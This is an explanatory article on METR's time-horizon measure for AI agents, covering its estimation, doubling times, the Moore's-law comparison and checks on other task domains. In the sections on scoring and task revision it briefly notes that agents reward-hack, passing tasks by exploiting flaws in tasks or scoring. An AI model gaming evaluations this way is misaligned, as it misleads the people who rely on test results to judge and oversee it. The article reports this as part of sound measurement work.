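# How fast AI agents' task horizons grow compared with other technologies

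## What a task horizon and a technology improvement rate measure

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line and a web browser, that let it work through a task in many steps without a person guiding each one. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, grades agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. On METR's tasks, mostly from software engineering, that length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Engineers and economists keep similar records for many other technologies, from the number of transistors on a chip to the price of a solar panel, and many of these measures also improve by a roughly constant percentage a year. The AI figure can therefore be compared with the others, provided it is clear what each number measures.

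### The time horizon of an AI agent

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure of an agent's time horizon, or task horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. METR also publishes horizons at 80%.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, on a set of 228 tasks that METR calls TH1.1. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the horizon at 4 minutes and explained that this means GPT-4, working alone, completes a software task that takes a person four minutes, such as looking up a fact on Google, about half the time.

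To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it calls baseliners, to make timed attempts at them. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timings. The agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

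Kwa and colleagues list example tasks and how long each takes a person. Answering a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, and finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine. GPT-4's horizon lies between those two. Rewriting part of a trading simulation for a graphics processor, with the aim of a thirtyfold speed-up, takes eight hours.

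GPT-4's four-minute horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long GPT-4 works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. METR doesn't count the agent's running time because it varies greatly with the company hosting the model and how the agent is set up. In a note on common misreadings, METR (2026) described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

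Some tasks as long as an agent's 50% horizon are well within its reach, while others are far outside it. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which it had estimated to have a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Requiring a higher success rate also shortens the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put GPT-4's 80% horizon under a minute. METR notes that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before anyone would delegate it, and that its task set is too small to measure horizons at that level.

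METR uses "task" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially divided among several people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check, so the human used for comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelance contractor than to someone who has worked on the project for years.

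### The improvement rate of a technology

Measuring how fast a technology improves requires a figure of merit, a quantity that represents how well the technology performs. For lamps it might be lumens per watt, and for computers it might be computations per second per dollar. The choice affects the measured rate because a technology can improve quickly in one respect and slowly in another.

Moore's law is the familiar example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, later a cofounder of Intel, wrote about how many components could fit on an integrated circuit. His figure of merit, as quoted in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, was "the complexity for minimum component costs", meaning the number of components on a chip at which each component is cheapest to make. This number had grown by roughly a factor of two per year, and Moore expected it to keep growing for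 at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so the projection implies a starting point of about 64 components.

Moore's *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) plotted newer data on the approximate component count of complex circuits against their year of introduction. His earlier projection of a doubling every year had come true, but he predicted a doubling every two years from then on, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Most people now use "Moore's law" to mean the two-year version. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies the count by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

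Once there is a series of measurements, the usual next step is to plot them on a logarithmic scale against time. On such a scale equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage therefore follows a straight line, and the slope of the line is the improvement rate. In symbols, if q(0) is the figure of merit at the start and q(t) its value after t years, then

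q(t) = q(0) × exp(kt)

and, taking natural logarithms of both sides,

ln q(t) = ln q(0) + kt.

The constant k is the continuous rate, and it is estimated by regressing the logarithm of the figure of merit on the date. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) use the same equation for a technology's cost, so k is negative when the technology improves.

Two other numbers carry the same information in a form that is easier to picture. The doubling time, T, is the time in which the quantity doubles. Setting exp(kT) equal to 2 gives

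T = ln(2) / k = 0.693 / k, or equally k = 0.693 / T.

The yearly compounded rate, r, is the percentage by which the quantity is larger after one year:

r = exp(k) − 1, or equally k = ln(1 + r).

For Moore's law, T is two years, so k is 0.693 / 2 = 0.347, or about 35% a year. The yearly compounded rate is exp(0.347) − 1 = 0.414, or about 41%. The compounded rate is higher because growth early in the year adds to the base for later growth, as with interest credited daily. At 41% a year, the count doubles in two years, since 1.414 × 1.414 ≈ 2. Farmer and Lafond's annual rate of "about 40%" for Moore's law is this compounded figure.

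Continuous and compounded rates are nearly the same for slow technologies. A continuous rate of 3%, for example, compounds to 3.05%. The gap widens as growth speeds up. Moore's original doubling every year has a continuous rate of 69% and a compounded rate of 100%. A list that mixes the two kinds of rate could easily get the order wrong near the top.

The continuous rate also has the advantage of treating costs and performance alike. If the price of a unit of computation halves every two years, it falls by 29% a year, while the amount of computation per dollar rises by 41% a year. The continuous rate is 35% a year for both, with a minus sign for the price.

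Not every technology has a rate like this. Farmer and Lafond compare coal, nuclear power and solar modules, all of which are used to generate electricity. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend. Nuclear power has generally become more expensive, by a factor of two or three. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330, from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. It halved about eleven times in those 57 years, or about once every five years. Farmer and Lafond observe that exponential improvement also occurs well outside computing, though in most cases it is much slower than in computer hardware.

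### One arithmetic for both

The time horizon fits this scheme without adjustment. The figure of merit is the horizon, in minutes of human time, and the date is the day the developer announced the model. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of about 2 seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, has a horizon of about 110 minutes. The ratio is 3,300, which is between eleven and twelve doublings in a little over six years, or about one every six months. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through all the leading models in between and got a doubling time of 207 days, or nearly seven months. Their doubling time is longer because o3 lies above the fitted line, and a calculation from two endpoints gives the last model far more weight than a regression does.

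Comparing slopes is also more robust than the wide interval around GPT-4's 3.5 minutes might suggest. If every horizon METR has published were ten times too long, correcting them would lower the line on the logarithmic scale without changing its slope, so the doubling time would stay the same. Agents would reach a given length 3.3 doublings later, which at seven months each is nearly two years, the delay that METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives for an error of this size. Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope more than the horizon of any one model for a similar reason, because a batch of unusually easy or hard tasks pushes all the estimates in the same direction. The slope would change, however, if the error were larger for recent models than for old ones, or the other way round.

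### How the comparison with Moore's law arose

When METR announced the result in March 2025, it called the trend a kind of Moore's law for AI agents. Others soon made the same comparison. AI Digest published an explainer titled *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, which it still kept up to date in March 2026, and the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that the models were improving "as if following the Moore's Law of AI". A New York Times article of April 2026, which also ran in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), began with Moore's chart and discussed what it would mean if METR's curve kept climbing in the same way.

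The New York Times article describes the length of task that an agent can complete "reliably", although the headline figure is for tasks that the agent fails half the time. It also says that Moore predicted a doubling every year and that the prediction held for more than fifty years, but Moore himself gave up the one-year pace after ten. The second mistake affects the comparison, because a doubling every seven months is less than twice as fast as Moore's 1965 rate but more than three times as fast as his 1975 rate.

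Moore's law describes only one technology, and people remember it because it was exceptional. Growing faster than Moore's law does not show where AI agents would rank among dozens or hundreds of technologies, some of which may have improved faster than AI agents. The first step is therefore to count how many technologies have improvement rates higher than the growth rate of the time horizon, with all rates in the same unit. This mostly requires choosing good data and converting it correctly.

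Arithmetic cannot settle whether the ranking makes sense. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's chart plots a statistical estimate, which depends on a model of how success falls off with human time, whereas Moore's law tracks a direct measurement of a physical quantity. Counting the transistors on two chips can confirm that one has twice as many as the other, but it is harder to say what an agent with an eight-hour horizon has twice as much of as an agent with a four-hour horizon. METR itself warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, each of which takes a person longer to fix. Twice the transistors do not make a computer twice as useful either, but the transistor count does not depend on how long people take to do anything. If human working time turns out to be an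 inconsistent unit, the time horizon could rank very high partly because of the scale on which METR measures it.

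## Choosing which growth rate of the task horizon to compare

METR has published several growth rates for the time horizon, with doubling times for software tasks ranging from 89 to 207 days. Over a year, the horizon grows 17-fold at the fastest of these rates and 3.4-fold at the slowest. Ranking AI agents among other technologies requires choosing one of these figures, which is easier after seeing how a doubling time is calculated from single attempts at tasks.

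### From attempts at tasks to a doubling time

METR's first task set, TH1, contains 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote these to measure models from before 2023. Another 97, from HCAST, take a person between 1 minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems for which the human time is fixed at eight hours.

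Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and METR now does six runs. Every run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks that give partial scores, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. On RE-Bench, this is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring, and correct the scores where needed.

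METR then fits a success curve to each agent's results. The formula is

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The fitted parameters for each agent are h, its 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is one half.

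Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and in 20% of its runs on four-hour tasks. The function σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, and it equals 0.2 when x is −1.386. With times in minutes, the two results give

β × (ln h − ln 15) = 1.386

β × (ln h − ln 240) = −1.386.

Adding the equations puts ln h halfway between ln 15 and ln 240, so h is the square root of 15 × 240, or 60 minutes. Subtracting them gives β = 2.773 / ln 16 = 1. The agent therefore has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. On the same curve, it would succeed once in three tries on two-hour tasks and once in 17 on 16-hour tasks.

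A real fit uses all the tasks at once. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that no family dominates the result. Kwa and colleagues call the fit fairly good, although success rates jump between the tasks of under a minute and the longer ones from HCAST. The formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian relax this assumption by fitting a flexible curve, or spline.

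The last step is to regress the logarithm of the horizon on the release date. Five of the horizons METR estimated on its second task set, TH1.1, are enough to show how this works. The last column gives the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes, which is the number of doublings from one minute to that horizon.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doublings from one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.81 |
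| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 5.91 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 8.32 |

A least-squares line through these five points gives a doubling time of 151 days. Without GPT-4, the line through the four models from 2025 gives 120 days. METR's own fits use more models, so they give somewhat different numbers, but they are just as sensitive to where the series begins.

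Kwa and colleagues tested how much a doubling time depends on the particular tasks and runs by recalculating it 10,000 times. Each time, they drew a new random sample of task families, then of tasks within those families, then of runs. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. This interval accounts for luck in choosing among tasks of the same general kind, but not for the possibility that all of them differ from the work people care about.

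### The published doubling times

METR published TH1 in March 2025 and TH1.1, with 228 tasks, in January 2026. In November 2026 it added TH2, a set of much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the report on that update, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months across TH1.1 and TH2. The table compares this figure with the earlier ones, all for the 50% horizon.

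| Task set | Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 2019 to April 2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| TH1 | 2019 to November 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | METR |
| TH1.1, with TH1 for models before 2023 | 2019 to November 2025 | 197 days | none given | METR |
| TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | METR |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | METR |
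| TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days | none given | METR |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | none given | METR |
| TH1.1 and TH2 | recent models, to November 2026 | 3.6 months (110 days) | 2.1 to 4.9 months (64 to 149 days) | Kinniment and colleagues |

Press coverage tends to omit the period over which a growth rate was measured. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes METR's original plot as showing a doubling every four months. METR originally found a doubling time of seven months. Four months is close to its later estimate of 131 days for models since 2023, so the Newsroom America article in effect attaches a newer, faster rate to the older chart.

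The 3.6-month figure is also quoted without a starting date. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats it from The Information, along with the finding that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Going from GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 to a 40-hour week by November 2026 takes about sixteen doublings of nearly six months each, so the 3.6-month rate can't describe the whole period since 2019. Starting from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 gives between four and five months per doubling, depending on when in 2026 GPT-6 Astra came out. A fit that begins in 2024 or later would match 3.6 months best, though the interval is wide enough to allow a start in 2023.

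### Why the figures differ

The starting date affects the growth rate most. Using only TH1, so that the tasks are the same throughout, the doubling time falls from 196 days for the whole period to 165 for models since 2023 and 109 for models since 2024. Kwa and colleagues had already found that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and took this as a possible sign that growth had sped up in 2024 and early 2025.

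It is harder to tell how much growth sped up, and when, because a short period contains few models. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 143 days from models released in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then, compared with 210 days historically. The two figures for 2024 differ by about 42 days, which is more than the gap between METR's two estimates for the period since 2023.

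Other measures of AI capability also suggest that progress really has sped up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, the benchmark WeirdML V2, but it could easily have missed a real acceleration there because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

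The second cause is the choice of tasks. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks from HCAST. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because they had confusing descriptions, were easy to reward-hack or had scoring errors. The new set lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. This makes the trend line steeper, because the estimates fell for models at the start of the period and rose for models at the end.

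GPT-4 and GPT-5 illustrate the size of this effect. On TH1, their horizons are 5.4 and 138 minutes, which is 4.7 doublings in the 877 days between their releases, or one every 188 days. On TH1.1, their horizons are 3.5 and 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings over the same period, or one every 148 days.

For all models since 2023, the change of tasks cut the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but the growth rate is 26% higher because it is inversely proportional to the doubling time. The growth rate is the relevant figure for comparisons with other technologies.

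The figure of 131 days lies just inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211, but METR warns against taking this to mean that little had changed. The interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1.1 keeps 155 of the 170 old tasks, some of them revised, so its result should have been closer to TH1's. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that TH1 and TH1.1 measure slightly different trends.

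METR also changed the software it uses to run agents when it introduced TH1.1, but this explains little of the shift. It ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, and each model had nearly the same horizon with both. The horizon for o3, for example, was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

The new tasks also barely changed the doubling time for the whole period, which was 196 days before and 197 after. METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1, so both trend lines use the same three starting points from TH1. With those points fixed, lower estimates for GPT-4 and higher ones for GPT-5 mostly bend the series upward. METR notes that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well.

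### Too few long tasks

The newest models' horizons are also hard to measure because the task sets contain few tasks that are difficult enough. TH1 had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and TH1.1 has 31. METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

An agent's horizon is the point on the success curve where it has an even chance of completing a task, and estimating that point requires failures as well as successes. If an agent completes nearly everything up to eight hours, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks, and different results on two or three of them would change it a lot. TH1 gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes with an upper limit of 1,268, more than four times as high. With the additional long tasks in TH1.1, the upper limit fell to 2.3 times the estimate.

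That improvement didn't last long. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because agents could complete nearly all the tasks in the set and the human times for long tasks were often guesses. In May 2026 METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1.

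An error in the newest model's horizon distorts a short trend much more than a long one. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, a span of nearly three years, the doubling time is 138 days if Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, 163 days at the low end of its interval, and 104 days at the high end. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, a span of less than a year, the corresponding doubling times are 97, 144 and 57 days. A regression through several models reduces this effect, but the fastest rates in METR's list still come from the shortest periods and depend on the models METR can measure least well.

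TH2 deals with part of this problem by adding tasks that take people far longer. However, Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates, and the title of the METR post includes the words "are getting harder to measure". The 3.6-month doubling time has the widest interval in the table relative to its size, from about 40% below the estimate to 36% above it.

Even so, the evidence that growth has been faster than the long-run rate is fairly strong, because a forecast based on the long-run rate has since proved too low. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for faster growth and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By November, agents were completing tasks about a working week long.

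We can run the same test on METR's other rates. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, doubling every 196 days gives 19 hours by the November 2026 update, doubling every 131 days gives 36 hours, and doubling every 89 days gives about 90 hours. A working week is 40 hours, so the 131-day rate came closest and the 89-day rate overshot. This is only a rough check, since TH2 differs from TH1.1 and the estimate for Opus 4.5 was uncertain by a factor of about two.

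### What happens when the human times are wrong

METR's calculation treats the time each task takes a human as exactly known, though it may be an estimate or the average of a few successful attempts. ErnestScribbler reran the analysis in November 2026 with that uncertainty included (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*), and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

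The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. People who gave up on a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finished, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower all horizons by a factor of 2.3.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, because the times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

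Such a bias would probably mean that horizons have grown faster than METR reports. If tasks around Opus 4.5's horizon would have taken the people who timed the short tasks one and a half times as long, Opus 4.5's horizon would be eight hours, and the doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would fall from 151 to 139 days. This 8% drop is about as large as any change ErnestScribbler found, but smaller than the 21% drop in the doubling time since 2023 when METR revised its tasks. The choice of tasks therefore seems to matter more than how precisely they are timed.

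### Why the data allow several trajectories

A doubling time assumes exponential growth. METR tested this assumption on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and found that an exponential fits much better than a straight line and also better than a hyperbola, which would make the horizon infinite at a finite date. Most of the models behind the faster recent estimates were released later, so the test provides little evidence about whether growth has sped up since.

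Growth that will eventually level off is harder to rule out. A logistic growth curve with a ceiling L has the form

h(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))),

where t is now the date and m is the date at which the horizon reaches half its ceiling. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, which leaves

h(t) ≈ L × exp(k(t − m)).

This is ordinary exponential growth. Doubling the ceiling L and moving m later by one doubling time gives the same expression, so early data can't distinguish a ceiling of one month from a ceiling of two months. When the horizon has reached 5% of its ceiling, the logistic curve is only 5% below the exponential. The horizons of the latest models are uncertain by a factor of two or more, which would hide a gap of that size.

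METR says it did not fit a logistic curve because the data show no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small differences between data sets produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. It is hard for the same reason to tell whether the speed-up since 2024 is a lasting change, a temporary burst or the start of continuous acceleration. The noisy horizons for a few recent models fit all three possibilities, which imply very different horizons in 2030.

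Ranking technologies by how fast they have improved requires their average rates over a stated period, which can be calculated whether or not the growth continues. Uncertainty about whether the latest rate will last matters more when someone treats that rate as a permanent property of AI agents and compares it with a rate that another technology sustained for decades.

### Whether the success level matters

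All the doubling times in the table are for 50% success. People who delegate work usually want better odds, but in METR's data the choice of success rate hardly affects the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon, a difference well within the margin of error.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple explanation. Suppose that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, and that any failure ruins the whole attempt. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

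p = exp(−λt),

where λ is the failure rate per minute of human time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In this model the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success level p:

t(p) = −ln(p) / λ.

The ratio of the horizon at success rate p to the horizon at success rate q is ln(p) / ln(q), which doesn't depend on λ and is therefore the same for every agent. For 80% and 50% it is 0.223 / 0.693 = 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

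Now let the failure rate fall exponentially as models improve, so that after y years λ = λ(0) × exp(−ky). The horizon becomes

t(p) = (−ln(p) / λ(0)) × exp(ky).

The success level appears only in the first factor, which stays constant over time. On a log scale, changing the success level therefore moves the line up or down without changing its slope, k. If the failure rate halves every seven months, the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons all double every seven months.

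Requiring a higher success rate still delays when agents reach a given task length. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, so it needs 1.6 more doublings to reach the same length. That takes about a year at Ord's figure of seven months per doubling, and about six months at 3.6 months per doubling. For 99% success the delay is 6.1 doublings, or about three and a half years at the slower pace and just under two years at the faster one.

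The model fits METR's data only roughly. Ord drew exponential curves over the results for six agents and found that they fit some agents better than METR's curves did and others worse. He considers the overall fit about equally good, and prefers the exponential because it has one adjustable number instead of two. He didn't run a formal statistical comparison. The measured 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while the model predicts a factor of about three.

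On about two-thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded in every run or failed in every run. This is stronger evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks. If each of those tasks had an even chance of success, six runs would all have the same result only about 3% of the time, so some tasks must be much harder for the agent than others of the same length. Ord anticipates this possibility and points out that averaging over tasks with different failure rates would produce a curve that falls more slowly at long task lengths than an exponential.

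The conclusion about doubling times still holds despite this objection, because it doesn't require a constant failure rate. If the failure rates on all tasks fall by the same proportion each year, the average success curve shifts right along the logarithmic time axis without changing shape, and horizons at all success levels grow at the same rate. The same is true of METR's own curve as long as the steepness β stays the same from one model to the next. METR estimates β separately for each agent, so its method doesn't force the 50% and 80% trends to agree. Their agreement is evidence that the curves have kept roughly the same shape.

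There is no such evidence for very high success levels. METR expects the 99% horizon to show a similar trend, but measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. The evidence therefore supports extending a comparison based on the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, but extending it to 99% requires extrapolation.

### Stating the rate

The claim "AI task horizons double every four months" is incomplete without the period, the task set and the success level. A complete version is "the 50% horizon on TH1 doubled every 196 days for models released from 2019 to November 2025". The growth rate differs little between the 50% and 80% success levels. Changing the task set from TH1 to TH1.1 raises the growth rate since 2023 by about a quarter, and starting the period in 2024 instead of 2019 raises the growth rate on TH1 by 80%.

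The 196-day figure is the best starting point for ranking AI agents against other technologies. It covers the longest period and has the narrowest interval relative to its size. Like growth rates calculated from other technologies' long records, it also averages over fast and slow periods. The 131-day and 3.6-month figures better reflect how fast agents have improved lately, so it makes sense to check whether using them changes the agents' rank. But they describe a fast period chosen after the fact, so it is fair to compare them with the fastest few years of other technologies, not with their long-run averages.

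## Checking whether other tasks and real work show the same rate

The 196-day doubling time comes mostly from software tasks that a program can score. If other work shows a different rate, the ranking of AI agents among technologies applies only to software tasks of this kind.

On other work, agents' horizons could be shorter or could grow more slowly. A horizon that is always 100 times shorter has the same doubling time, so only slower growth would change the ranking. If the horizon on METR's tasks doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon on other work doubles every seven months, the gap between them triples each year. Measuring the gap once doesn't show whether it is constant or widening.

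### Horizons on other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated most of its horizons without running new tasks. METR picked nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate human times and find public scores for many leading models. For multiple-choice questions, it adjusted the success curve for lucky guesses.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage for each model. One number can't determine both the horizon and the steepness of the success curve, so in those cases METR assumed the average steepness it had found on its software tasks. There, doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of success.)

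This assumption affects the growth rate. Let s be the drop in log-odds when a task becomes twice as long, and g the rise in log-odds each month as models improve. At a fixed success rate, the horizon doubles when the monthly gains add up to s, so

doubling time in months = s / g.

The same gain in success lengthens the horizon more when the curve is flatter, meaning s is smaller. If the best score on a benchmark of only 20-minute tasks rises from 50% to 60%, the log-odds rise by 0.405. With s at 0.6, that is 0.68 doublings, and the horizon grows from 20 to 32 minutes. With s at 0.3, it is 1.35 doublings, and the horizon grows to 51 minutes.

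METR tested the shortcut on its own software tasks by estimating horizons from overall scores alone. These estimates were within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| One of these: a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest | in the same range | about 3 months |
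| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's driver assistance | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

The fastest rate in the table depends heavily on how METR estimated human times. The AIME is an American contest with 15 questions in three hours. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, then lengthened each estimate to account for people who fail. It put a strong student's success rate at 98% on the first question and 10% on the last, which widens the range from fivefold to almost fiftyfold. A model that progresses from solving only the easiest question to solving the hardest therefore gains 5.6 doublings instead of 2.3. Without the correction, the doubling time would be roughly seven months instead of three. The correction is reasonable, since a question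 that most people fail is harder than its working time suggests, but METR did not apply it to its software tasks.

Computer use is the clearest case of short horizons that grow at the usual rate. The benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena have agents operate programs and websites as a person would, and in March 2025 agents' horizons on them were about 50 times shorter than in the other domains. At four months per doubling, closing that gap would take 5.6 doublings, or just under two years. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind. Poor mouse control may account for some of the gap, since OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate clicks.

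Tesla's Full Self-Driving software improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year. METR used a different method for driving, where mean time between failures is already a valid measure. Under Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon is 0.693 times the mean time between failures, so the two measures double at the same pace.

Driving was also the only domain METR examined outside benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, so developers can easily train models on similar ones, and METR suggests that people may build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon. Both would make growth faster on benchmarks than on other work. But driving differs from software in many other ways, so this one slow case can't establish that benchmarks explain the difference in growth.

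METR found no usable time horizon for video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR wondered whether long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that records how much of each video matters to the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

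METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question hardly depends on the length of the video. People can also skip around in a video player, so video length isn't a good measure of their working time. METR excludes a benchmark when s is below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because it considers the link between human time and success too weak for a horizon to mean much.

### Text-based tasks from many occupations

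All the domains in METR's study except driving have correct answers or automatic scoring. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, instead asked people with relevant job experience to judge the work. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, and used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time. Their study covered 6,648 of these tasks.

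For each task, the researchers prepared up to two concrete examples, and five of 41 models answered each one. Workers reported how long the task takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would receive them. A score of 7 or more means the manager could use the answer without edits. Most tasks take a person between one and ten hours, though some take less than a minute and others more than a week.

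60% of the answers scored at least 7, and longer tasks were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, a drop of about 6.6 percentage points from the average success rate. When Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the relationship using Kwa and colleagues' data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, four times as much.

They considered several explanations for the difference. METR's set includes tasks that take only a few seconds, but removing the shortest ones only reduced the slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Workers may misjudge how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their estimates would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 in the median case to explain the whole difference. Mixing strong and weak models didn't explain it either, since the curves for single models were mostly just as flat.

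Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task probably matters more. METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, are relatively deterministic, and one mistake can ruin the result. The occupational tasks often have many acceptable answers. The subject seems to matter less, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was only 0.29.

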